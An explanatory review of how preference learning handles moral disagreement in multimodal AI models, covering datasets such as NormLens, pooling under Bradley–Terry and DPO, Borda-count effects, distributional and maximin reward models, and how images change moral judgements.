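# Teaching multimodal AI models moral preferences when people disagree

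## What does it mean for a model to learn moral preferences from people who disagree?

Preference learning trains an AI model on people's comparisons, ratings or rankings instead of on correct answers. Developers use it for questions where nobody can write an answer key, such as moral ones. But most developers still give the model a single verdict per item, taken from a majority vote or an average of people's judgements. Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to keep the conflicting judgements so that a model can represent them. They began with text, and their work on multimodal models, which read or produce images, is more recent and still limited.

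### One photograph, three verdicts

*Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced NormLens, a dataset of about 2,200 pairs, each an image and a short description of something a person might do in that setting. For each pair, five human raters judged whether the action was morally wrong, okay, or physically impossible in the scene shown. When the image showed a concert and the action was "reading a book", the raters gave all three answers. One called reading there rude, while others found it okay or impractical.

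The raters seem to differ over what an audience owes the performers, and perhaps over whether manners are a moral matter at all, but none of them has plainly misread the picture. Suppose three of the five answered "okay", one "wrong" and one "impossible". The majority label, the answer most raters gave, is then "okay". A photograph of two people reading together on a sofa, which all five raters might approve, would get the same label. A model trained on these two labels can't learn that only one of the cases is contested. The vote also discards the raters' reasons, including the difference between "rude" and "impractical". A soft label, which records the share of raters behind each answer, would at least preserve the split of 60, 20 and 20 per cent.

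Splits like this are common in NormLens. The raters were unanimous on 934 situations, used two of the three verdicts on 1,049, and used all three on 230. Han and colleagues left those 230 out of their evaluation but released them for others to study. On the two-verdict situations, they counted a model's answer as right if any rater had given it, so random guessing scores about 67 per cent. This scoring accepts the minority verdict but doesn't test whether a model can identify which verdict is the minority one. Han and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that averaging can mask valid minority views.

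Older datasets went further and removed the disputes. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected more than 130,000 text-only scenarios, had several workers relabel each one, and discarded those with low agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. That was reasonable for testing whether a language model knows widely shared moral judgements, but it makes the dataset poorly suited to teaching a model anything else. By contrast, *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a study of human and machine judgements on text-only scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, treats disagreement as meaningful instead of as rater error, and warns that majority labels can obscure minority perspectives.

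### Models that judge, and models whose pictures people judge

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. When shown the concert, it produces the verdict itself. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) test such models on 21,977 actions set in 8,444 images. They ask the model for a moral acceptability rating from 1 to 5 for each action in its context, then compare it with the mean of three human ratings. Three raters who answer 1, 3 and 5 therefore set the same target as three who all answer 3. Other tests are coarser. For example, *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested thirteen models on images from two benchmarks using only two labels, morally wrong and not morally wrong.

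A text-to-image model produces an image from a written prompt without judging it, and the moral question arises when people look at the result. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 raters scored 1,000 prompt–image pairs for harmfulness, with roughly 20 to 30 raters on each pair. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Harmfulness overlaps with morality but is not the same, since a person can find a picture distressing and still think that nobody did wrong in making it.

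When people disagree, a vision-language model can answer that opinions differ, while a text-to-image model can only generate an image or refuse. Any image it generates will suit some viewers better than others.

### How preference learning works

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) describe the standard procedure in *PAL* before proposing their own. The standard one begins when a rater sees a prompt and two outputs, A and B, and picks one. For a vision-language model, the prompt might be the concert photograph with the question "Is it all right to read a book here?", and the outputs are two written answers. For a text-to-image model, the prompt is a description and the outputs are two pictures.

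The Bradley–Terry model then links those choices to scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when A is one point ahead, and about 0.95 when A is three points ahead.

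Nobody knows the scores in advance, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is a neural network, r_θ(x, y), that takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a number; θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. For each comparison, write y_w for the output the rater preferred and y_l for the one the rater rejected. The training loss is

−log P(y_w over y_l) = −log [1 / (1 + exp(r_θ(x, y_l) − r_θ(x, y_w)))]

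The loss is large when the network scores the rejected output above the preferred one, and training adjusts θ to reduce the loss over all the pairs. Once trained, the reward model can score outputs that no human has compared. Developers use these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the generating model to produce high-scoring outputs. They also use them to pick the highest-scoring of several candidates.

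Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It trains the generating model on the pairs directly, with the loss

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives output y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a frozen copy from before the training. The positive number β sets how strongly the method keeps the new model close to the frozen copy, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The logarithm of each ratio measures how much more likely the output has become since training began. Multiplied by β, this logarithm replaces the score r, so the whole expression is the Bradley–Terry loss without a separate reward model. Developers cannot compute π(y | x) exactly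 for many text-to-image models, so they use an approximation.

Neither loss has a variable for the rater, so each output gets one score for everybody. Chen and colleagues object that the standard approach assumes all humans share a single ranking and treats departures from it as noise. On that assumption, the vote of the rater who found the concert reader rude counts as a random error rather than a settled opinion. How much her vote affects the pooled scores depends on the mathematics of the fit.

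### Disagreement between people and conflict within one person

"Plural values" can mean that different people reach different verdicts, as they did on the concert, or that one person holds several values that conflict. A concertgoer may care about courtesy to the musicians and also believe that people should be free to do harmless things, so she may hesitate. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the philosophical version of this second problem, in which duties conflict and have exceptions, and an agent has to work out which duty is most binding.

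When people disagree, a developer can keep the vote shares or fit a preference model to each person. When values conflict, the developer can score each value separately and postpone the trade-off. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes this second approach as a multi-objective benchmark, in which one model is a clear improvement on another only if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. If each model does better on some objective, comparing them requires a rule for combining the scores into one number, and choosing that rule is itself a moral decision.

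Two raters may hold the same values but weigh them differently, or reach the same verdict for unrelated reasons. A dataset that records only verdicts doesn't show why raters agree or disagree. For example, two raters may both find it acceptable to read at a concert, one because it harms no one and the other because the music doesn't deserve attention, and the dataset would record only that they agree.

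### Where the list of values comes from

Scoring each value separately requires a list of values, and builders of image datasets have often taken theirs from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into a few types. The original five are care (avoiding the suffering of others), fairness (equal treatment and reciprocity), loyalty to one's group, authority (respect for hierarchy) and purity (concerns about contamination and the sacred). *MM-MoralBench* (2024), an image benchmark for vision-language models, uses six foundations. *MoralCLIP* (2025), which describes the theory as widely adopted, applies it to CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a common space.

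Psychologists dispute moral foundations theory. Researchers usually test it with a 30-item questionnaire, and if the theory is right, people's answers should fall into five clusters. Zakharin, Bates and Jonason (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, reviewed the attempts to confirm this and found that the five-cluster model did not fit well in any of them. In the questionnaire's original study, the model scored 0.824 on a standard index of fit, below the conventional threshold of 0.95. Their own model did fit, but it needed seven foundations, with loyalty to clan separate from loyalty to country and purity separate from sanctity, as well as several broader factors. They also note that critics have asked why these five foundations should count as fundamental and why others, such as heroism, are missing.

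The evidence is even weaker outside the West. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of psychological measures, reports that the five-factor model failed to converge in a study of 27 countries. A revised questionnaire has done better. It splits fairness into equality (equal treatment) and proportionality (reward according to merit), as Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) explain in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*.

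That split shows how a faulty list can distort training data. If a manager pays the fastest worker double, one rater may condemn the decision and another defend it, both on grounds of fairness. A dataset with a single fairness score would merge the two views and lose a disagreement its makers meant to keep. The concert raises a different problem, because rudeness doesn't clearly fit any of the five categories. It might belong under authority, as a lack of respect, or under care, because the musicians may be hurt. Poor fit is direct evidence against the questionnaire and only indirect evidence against the theory, but a developer who uses the categories as training labels takes on both problems.

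### Three ways to represent a split

Suppose a developer has kept the votes and wants the model to use them. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims, which they define for language models but in terms general enough to apply to other systems.

Under Overton pluralism, a model gives every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if significant parts of the population agree with it. A model asked about the concert would reply that many people would not mind, some would find it rude to the performers, and others would call it impractical. Someone has to decide how much support a view needs to be included. If the threshold is too low, the model makes fringe opinions seem more widely held than they are, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest countering this by stating how much support each view has. Because a reply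 has to cover several views, the method does not suit a test that accepts only one word.

Under steerable pluralism, the model answers faithfully from the point of view of a specified person, group or value. If it is told to judge the concert as a professional musician would, it might answer "wrong". That answer is faithful only if it reflects what professional musicians actually think. A changed answer isn't enough to show this, since the model could be acting out a stereotype. Musicians presumably disagree among themselves too, so giving one answer for all of them would amount to taking a majority vote within the group.

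Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer as often as the reference population does. With the split assumed above, it would answer "okay" in about 60 runs out of 100, "wrong" in 20 and "impossible" in 20. This is useful for simulating a survey but much less so for giving advice, because a person who asks once gets only one verdict and has a one-in-five chance of being told that she would be doing wrong. The model also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

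Researchers disagree about whether these definitions cover personalization, which means fitting a model to a single user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as a case of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat it as a related but separate subject, because predicting one user's preferences correctly does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Their distinction is worth keeping. Chen and colleagues fit separate weights to each user and call the result pluralistic, but whether it is depends on which of these usages one adopts.

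### Whose disagreement?

A claim to any of the three forms is incomplete until it names a reference population, the defined set of people whose judgements the model is meant to represent. Wu and Bodhwani treat this as a second and separate choice, and sort the options into a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup. The choice can reverse the result. Adapting their hypothetical example to the concert, imagine two groups of equal size, regular concertgoers and everyone else. Of the regulars, 80 per cent call reading wrong; of the others, 20 per cent do. Over both groups together the figure is

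0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

A model could also get the groups the wrong way round, predicting 20 per cent for the regulars and 80 per cent for the others. Its overall figure would also be 50 per cent, which matches the population exactly, but its prediction for each group would be wrong by 60 percentage points. Using smaller groups doesn't necessarily fix this, because each extra division leaves fewer respondents per group and makes the estimates less reliable.

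Image studies differ in whose judgments they collect. Park and colleagues define alignment as agreement with their English-speaking raters from the United States and Britain. The NormLens raters lived in Canada, Britain and the United States. Each image received five votes, so one person can shift a share by 20 percentage points, which is too coarse to show how a country divides. Rastogi and colleagues recruited nearly equal numbers of people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. This design is good for comparing groups, but the raw totals would need reweighting to represent a national population.

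### Text came first

Most methods for preserving disagreement come from work on language models, and a result in text has to be tested on images before anyone can assume it holds there. Much of the work on images is about something other than morality. Park and colleagues list several multimodal benchmarks that concern safety, such as whether a model refuses a harmful request. Chen and colleagues tested their method on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated images, which mainly reflect taste. *MoralCLIP* notes that most datasets built for moral analysis contain only text.

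Any study is therefore worth checking for four elements: images, moral judgement, plurality and training. Each of the five main datasets and methods introduced so far fully or partly lacks at least one.

| Study | Material | Question put to people | Treatment of disagreement | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Text | Moral | Low-agreement items thrown out | Language models, on the agreed labels |
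| Han and colleagues | Images and text | Moral, with an option for "impossible" | Votes kept; three-way splits left out of the evaluation | Models fine-tuned on machine-written judgements |
| Park and colleagues | Images and text | Moral | Mean of three ratings | None; a test set |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Prompts and generated images | Harm | Individual ratings kept, with each rater's group | None; prompting only |
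| Chen and colleagues | Text; generated images | Preference between summaries or images | Separate weights for each person | Reward models |

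## What happens to moral disagreement when all the votes are pooled?

When raters disagree and a developer fits one reward model to all their comparisons, the scores follow a voting rule that few developers have deliberately chosen. This rule can fail to select an option that nearly everyone would accept. Much of the research on this problem is mathematical and applies to any kind of output, but most of the experiments use text.

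### Three options for one picture

Suppose a user asks a text-to-image model for a picture that some people find offensive. The system can show the picture, show it with a warning, or block it. Sixty per cent of raters rank these options in that order, from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent rank them in reverse. Raters compare the options in pairs, and every pair comes up equally often. In each pair, 60 per cent of raters choose the more permissive option.

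The Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability, can't reproduce all three results. If "show" beats the warning 60 to 40 and the warning beats "block" by the same margin, the formula implies that 69 per cent prefer "show" to "block", but the true figure is 60. The best fit ranks "show" first, with rewards of about 0.27 for "show", 0 for the warning and −0.27 for "block". It predicts that 57 per cent prefer the higher-ranked of two neighbouring options and 63 per cent prefer "show" to "block".

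The comparisons leave out how much each outcome matters to people. Suppose the two groups have the following utilities, numbers for how good they consider each option.

| Option | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Mean utility | Lowest utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Show with a warning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Block | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.27 |

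The warning is best on average by a wide margin. Compared with "show", it lowers the value for the majority by 0.1 and raises it for the minority by 0.9. But rankings alone can't distinguish this case from one where both groups value the warning at 0.1 instead of 0.9. The answers and fitted rewards would be the same, even though "show" really would be best on average.

Reinforcement learning then enlarges the lead. In the ideal case, it multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The reward is r, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If the model began by choosing each option a third of the time, a β of 0.1 would raise "show" to about 93 per cent. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow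 this way.

### The Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model, such as who the rater is. They proved the general result that pooled preference learning with hidden context ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another output. In the example, the averages against the other two options are 0.6 for "show", 0.5 for the warning and 0.4 for "block".

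At the minimum of the training loss, no small change to an output's score can reduce the loss, so the average win rate the model predicts for each output must equal the actual one. For "show", the predictions of 57 and 63 per cent average 60, which matches its actual win rate. Because an output's predicted win rate rises with its score, the scores must rank the outputs in the same order as their actual win rates.

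The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any output any score. Halpern and colleagues relax the assumption of uniform sampling. Outputs that appear more often as opponents then count for more in the average. Real training never exactly meets the other two assumptions, so the theorem describes an ideal case that real training approximates.

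Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, apart from some unusual cases, it ranks outputs in the same order as mean utility when raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. Inattention might produce deviations like these, but moral disagreement often won't. In the example, everyone agrees about the warning, but people split sharply over the other two options. The same researchers prove that no method can always recover the order of mean utilities from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are.

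According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable outputs over polarising ones, and critics complain that it favours blandness. In this example, the compromise option, the warning, doesn't win because it loses to "show" by as much as it beats "block". If the 40 per cent instead put the warning first and blocking second, everyone would prefer the warning to "block". Its Borda count would rise to 0.7, against 0.6 for "show", and it would win even though 60 per cent would rather have no warning.

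The minority could bring this about by lying. If its members prefer blocking but claim to prefer the warning, they get an outcome worth 0.9 to them instead of one worth 0. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to lie under the Borda count in general.

The warning's new lead also depends on which candidates the developer included. Without "block", "show" wins 60 to 40. Adding three near-identical copies of the picture without a warning also puts "show" ahead, with an average of 0.54 to the warning's 0.52, because each copy is one more opponent that beats the warning. Halpern and colleagues discuss near-copies as a problem for text, where a model can phrase one answer in many ways. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to outputs that are close to many others, although someone must still decide when two outputs count as close. The problem probably applies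 to images too, because a text-to-image model can make many similar pictures from one prompt.

Taking a majority label for each pair before fitting the reward model changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks outputs by how many head-to-head majorities they win. "Show" wins both of its comparisons in either version of the example, and the preferences of the 40 per cent do not appear in the training data.

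### Learning a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model estimates a distribution of rewards for each output instead of one number. In the simpler version, the model gives output a a mean μ_a and a standard deviation σ_a. When a rater prefers a to b, the loss is

−log Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The other version gives a probability to each of several fixed reward levels, so it can represent two separate camps. In both, a wide distribution marks an output that people may be judging by different standards. Developers can inspect such outputs, or they can make the system risk-averse by penalising wide distributions.

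The version with fixed levels can fit the three-option example exactly. It can give "show" a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, reverse those probabilities for "block", and fix the warning's reward at 0.9, but it fits equally well with the warning at 0.1. The method can therefore represent the split over showing and blocking, but the data still don't determine how good the warning is. A strongly risk-averse system would choose the warning at either value, even at 0.1, where both groups think it is barely better than their worst outcome.

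Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on text conversations in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, so the hidden context was the criterion. They then used jailbreak prompts, written to get around a model's safety training, to check whether each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. The standard model did so for 25.1 per cent of the prompts. The version with fixed levels did so for 32.1 per cent, but for only 13.4 per cent once risk aversion was added. Its accuracy at predicting which answer raters found more helpful stayed at 66.2 per cent, slightly below the standard model's 68.2. The method also estimated how much of the variation in reward the visible text explained. In the simpler version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the researchers mixed the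 two. The experiment shows that the method can detect a clash between two labelling criteria, but it did not test whether the method can find moral camps among people who all answer the same question.

The spreads can also mislead, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They therefore add two yes-or-no labels to each output, for whether it passes a lower and a higher threshold of quality. If 84 per cent of judgements put a picture above a lower threshold of 0, and 50 per cent put it above a higher threshold of 1, a normal distribution must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. Adding the labels improved results on four text datasets. However, the labels came from other reward models and model judges, so the estimate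 of human disagreement may partly reflect those models' judgements.

A normal distribution also has only one peak, but *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated human ratings often fall into separate clusters. For "show", which raters score either 0 or 1, the peak would sit near 0.6, a score no rater gives.

### Would a different voting rule help?

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining individual preferences into a group decision, offers many alternatives to Borda. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs training losses that correspond to different voting rules, so a developer can choose the rule openly. Theorists compare such rules by axioms, the conditions a fair rule should meet. One of the weakest is unanimity, which requires A to score higher than B if every rater prefers A.

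The Borda count satisfies unanimity, but a reward model trained on the same votes can violate it. Ge and colleagues proved this in 2024 for reward models that score outputs by a weighted sum of fixed features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes their construction, in which two outputs have almost identical features, and the weights that best fit all the other comparisons rank this pair the wrong way round. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. These proofs show that failures can occur, but not how often they do.

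Other rules use majorities directly. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the outputs so that no alternative would win a majority against it on average. It is most useful when majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because it can spread probability among all three. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model towards such a lottery by having it compete against versions of itself.

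These methods have a better worst-case guarantee than pooled rewards. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the loss as the highest achievable mean utility divided by the mean utility a method delivers. In the example, pooling gives 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. In the worst case, the ratio for pooled rewards grows at least in proportion to η, which measures how consistently raters choose the option they value more. Nash learning limits the worst-case ratio to about half of η, and no rule that uses one anonymous comparison per rater can do substantially better.

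That guarantee doesn't help here. A majority prefers "Show" to each of the other two options, so the maximal lottery chooses it with probability 1 and the ratio stays at 1.5. To choose the warning, a rule needs information about how much people care or some reason to protect the minority.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take the second route. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their method looks for the model π that solves

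max over π of [ min over groups u of E(r_u) ] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here r_u is the reward function of group u, E(r_u) is the group's average reward from the model's outputs, and the KL term penalises distance from the original model π_ref. Without the penalty, the maximin rule scores the warning 0.9 and each of the other options 0, so it selects the warning.

The method works without predefined groups. It starts with a fixed number of reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best explains her choices. It then retrains each reward model on its own raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the generating model to increase that group's reward.

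The 0.9 in the example came from the utilities, but this method has to learn its rewards from comparisons. If raters always follow their rankings, each group's reward model will place the warning exactly halfway between that group's best and worst options. The worst-off group then does no better with the warning than with a coin toss between showing and blocking. Raters provide more information when they don't always make the same choice. For example, if members of the majority choose "show" over the warning only slightly more than half the time, the reward model can learn that they find the two almost equally good.

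Chakraborty and colleagues ran their tests on text, using GPT-4 in place of human raters. With ten majority raters to one minority rater, a single pooled reward model predicted the majority's choices with 71.6 per cent accuracy and the minority's with 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 also judged the trained language models against the original one on 50 prompts. For one pair of groups, the maximin model won 57.5 per cent of comparisons on the first group's criteria and 60 per cent on the second's. The pooled model won 56 and 52 per cent when trained on an even split, and 55.1 and 45.1 per cent when trained at ten to one. The even split is the better comparison because the maximin groups were also of equal size, but with only 50 prompts, differences of a few points mean little.

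A small minority may also get less protection in practice than the maximin formula is meant to give. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) repeated a smaller film-review experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues and found that the minority's scores under maximin fell as its share of the data shrank. A reward model for a group needs examples from that group, and a small group supplies few. *SharedRep-RLHF* therefore uses everyone's data to learn the traits that groups have in common.

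*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the same idea to DPO by giving more weight to whichever group has the largest training loss. In the three-option example, the two rankings are exact opposites, so any departure from a three-way tie raises the loss of at least one group. The safest solution is to leave the model unchanged, so the model becomes no more likely to choose the warning.

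### Does maximin give too much power to small groups?

The example has only two groups, and both find the warning acceptable. If a third group, making up 1 per cent of people, values blocking at 1 and both other options at 0, then every option is worth 0 to some group. If the model may choose at random, the maximin solution is to show the picture without a warning half the time and block it the other half, which gives every group 0.5. Always showing the warning would give 99 per cent of people 0.9. The maximin solution would be the same if the third group were one person in a million.

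*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves a general version of this trade-off. Maximizing an average can mean sacrificing a set of preferences, if it is rare enough, for small gains elsewhere, whereas the maximin objective depends only on the worst-served preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Identifying the worst-off group is also technically difficult because comparisons determine a group's rewards only up to an added constant, as Fang and colleagues note for the Bradley–Terry model. Adding 1 to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as worst off. A developer could instead measure how far each group falls short of its own best outcome, but would still have to assume that one unit of reward means the same in every group. Chakraborty and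 colleagues use such a shortfall in their theory, but their algorithm compares the rewards themselves.

Defenders of maximin can reply that a strong preference isn't necessarily an unreasonable one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students, but this information may determine whether the poorer users can afford to study. Averaging votes would remove it. However, the maximin formula treats a group with a great deal at stake the same way as a group of zealots.

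Another reply is that developers rarely give every small faction its own group. Chakraborty and colleagues fitted two reward models in their larger experiments, so a faction of 1 per cent would have been placed in one of those two groups. Grouping people this way limits a small faction's power, but it would equally limit the protection of a vulnerable 1 per cent. Choosing the number of groups is therefore a moral decision, even though it looks like a technical one.

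A better answer is a rule between the average and the minimum. *Projection Optimization* (2025) sets out a family of such rules, with maximin at one extreme and adjustable weights for groups. Halpern and colleagues mention Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. In the example with the extra 1 per cent, counting each person once, Nash welfare would have the model warn about 98 times in 100 and block about twice. The small group gets a little of what it wants, roughly in line with its numbers, and nearly everyone else keeps the compromise. The objection therefore applies to strict maximin but not to protecting minorities in general. To use Nash welfare, a developer still needs people's utilities, which can't be worked out from a single comparison per rater.

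### What researchers have tried on images

Pooling is still normal practice for images. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a single Bradley–Terry reward model on about 5 million votes between images from more than 100 text-to-image models. The votes date from April 2025 to June 2026 and mainly reflect visual quality and taste.

Some image reward models also use distributions, though for a different purpose. *HPSv3* (2025) gives each picture a mean and a spread, as the simpler version of distributional preference learning does, but uses the spread to account for uncertain or mistaken labels. *Z-Reward* (2026) trains on the distribution of raters' scores for qualities such as realism, after discarding the highest and lowest score. If four raters gave a picture 4 out of 5 and one gave it 1, this step would remove the only objection.

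The maximin and group-robust experiments described above all used text. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends one of the social choice rules, Nash learning, to images by applying the idea to diffusion models, the most common type of text-to-image model.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) describes LIVS, a dataset in which people compared generated images on several criteria chosen by their communities and could also answer "neutral". DPO requires one winner per pair, so the project reduced the separate criteria to a single label before training. It kept the neutral answers in its evaluation and treats them as a possible reason for further discussion.

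Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, take the opposite approach to maximin. They showed 25 people two pictures for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat", and 18 preferred the left one. The training dataset recorded the right one as the winner, so its label agreed with the other seven. Their method compares several saved versions of the model during training and gives a pair less weight when the versions' predictions contradict its label or keep changing. This makes sense for careless answers, but Zhang and colleagues also apply it to what they call valid but niche preferences. Their evidence that minority labels do harm comes from reversing labels at random, which cut one model's score on an automatic quality measure from 0.16 to 0 when 20 per cent were reversed. Random reversals resemble mistakes, whereas people with a different moral view would disagree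 consistently and on particular pictures. The quality measures are also models of general human preference, so they can't measure what the seven dissenters lose.

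## What does a picture change in a moral judgement?

A written description gives every rater the same facts. When there is a picture, people and models have to work out some of the facts themselves, and what they notice can change how they judge an action, even when it is described in the same words.

A picture can make an action seem more acceptable. Accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger sounds risky, but Park and colleagues report that raters found it neutral when the image showed a visibly overheated person and a concerned adult in a public place. A picture can also make an action seem worse. Reading a book is harmless, but not when the photograph shows the reader driving a car, the example Han and colleagues used to introduce NormLens. Sometimes the picture changes what we understand the action to be. "He goes through a stranger's pockets" sounds like theft, but if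 the photograph shows a paramedic kneeling beside an unconscious patient, the man is probably looking for identification.

A picture makes disagreement harder to interpret. Two raters who differ over the bottle of water may have different attitudes to risk, or one may not have noticed how hot the person looks. Vote shares don't distinguish between these cases, but a developer who wants to preserve moral disagreement would want to keep only the difference in values.

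### How much survives in a caption?

The easiest way to reuse a text method is to caption the picture and give the caption to a language model. Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *Visual moral inference and communication*, measured what captioning loses. They used 2,941 photographs that about 2,000 people had rated on a five-point scale from blameworthy to praiseworthy, and had a commercial service write the captions. They used the image-and-caption model CLIP to turn each photograph and caption into a list of numbers, and fitted a linear model to predict the ratings from these numbers.

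On photographs held back for testing, the captions explained 43 per cent of the variation in moral ratings and the photographs 67 per cent. Using both was hardly better than using the photographs alone. With the colour removed, the photographs still explained 62 per cent.

Longer captions, written with moral questions in mind, would probably narrow the gap. But a second commercial service would not caption some of the sensitive images, so a text-only system could lose the pictures that most need a moral judgement. The study used average ratings as its targets, so it doesn't show whether captions preserve disagreement.

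### Everyday norms in NormLens

Han and colleagues wanted actions that are normally fine but wrong in a particular setting. They gave ChatGPT descriptions of images and asked for an action that would be acceptable there and a different setting where it would be wrong. For two people on a sofa, the action might be reading a book, which would be wrong while driving a car. ChatGPT then filtered out actions that were impossible or still acceptable in the new setting, and the researchers searched 1.4 million image descriptions for a matching photograph. Human raters judged a sample of the resulting pairs.

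ChatGPT had predicted that every action would be wrong, but the raters often disagreed. When they were unanimous, they called 187 actions wrong, 350 okay and 397 impossible. The 187 are the best evidence in the dataset that a visible setting can overturn an everyday norm. However, the raters never judged the same actions without the photographs, so this is not a controlled comparison. We have only ChatGPT's judgement and common sense as grounds for thinking the actions are normally fine. That is enough for an action like reading a book, but perhaps not for every action.

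NormLens contains about 10,000 judgements, each with a written explanation. A second worker reviewed every explanation, and Han and colleagues discarded the judgement if the reviewer disagreed. This removes careless answers, but a reviewer may also have rejected a sincere minority view, turning a four-to-one split into a unanimous verdict. Unanimously "wrong" situations kept an average of 4.30 votes out of five, compared with 4.76 for "impossible" ones, so reviewers rejected about 14 per cent of the votes in the first group and 5 per cent in the second. The review took place before the researchers set aside the three-way splits, so NormLens may understate how much its raters disagreed.

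The models' performance depended on the visual context. With only the action, GPT-4 scored 43 per cent on the unanimous situations, where guessing scores 33, and recognised 31 per cent of the wrong actions. With a machine-written caption of the photograph, it scored 75 per cent and recognised 62 per cent of the wrong actions. The vision-language models of the time, which received the photographs directly, scored between 34 and 42 per cent. Captions therefore worked much better here than Zhu and colleagues' results might suggest. A caption that mentions driving is often enough to choose between three verdicts, but a five-point rating may depend on details that the caption omits.

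Han and colleagues also fine-tuned models on about 90,000 situations that ChatGPT had written and judged. One vision-language model, LLaVA, improved from 34 to 50 per cent, but its accuracy on acceptable actions fell from 99 to 92 per cent. Each training situation had a single verdict from ChatGPT, so the training data included no human disagreement.

### The same dilemma as text, caption and image

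In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's verdict depends on the form in which it receives a dilemma. Their benchmark, Moral Dilemma Simulation, generates 84,240 variations on 23 dilemmas. It draws each scene in the style of a simple computer game and prints the dilemma underneath, as part of the image. In one dilemma, a child must decide whether to let an older relative eat with unwashed hands, a conflict between authority and purity.

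Each model answered yes or no under three conditions. In the text condition, it received the written dilemma. In the caption condition, it first described the image and transcribed the printed words, then answered from what it had written. In the image condition, it received only the image. The six models were LLaVA 1.6 34B, two sizes of Qwen3-VL (8B and 32B), Llama 3.2 90B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

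With text, most models' choices depended on how many lives were at stake. Llama chose to act about 10 per cent of the time when acting would kill ten people for each one saved, and about 60 per cent when it would save ten for each one killed. With images, it acted 30 to 35 per cent of the time regardless of the numbers. LLaVA changed even more, from acting about 10 per cent of the time with text to nearly always with images.

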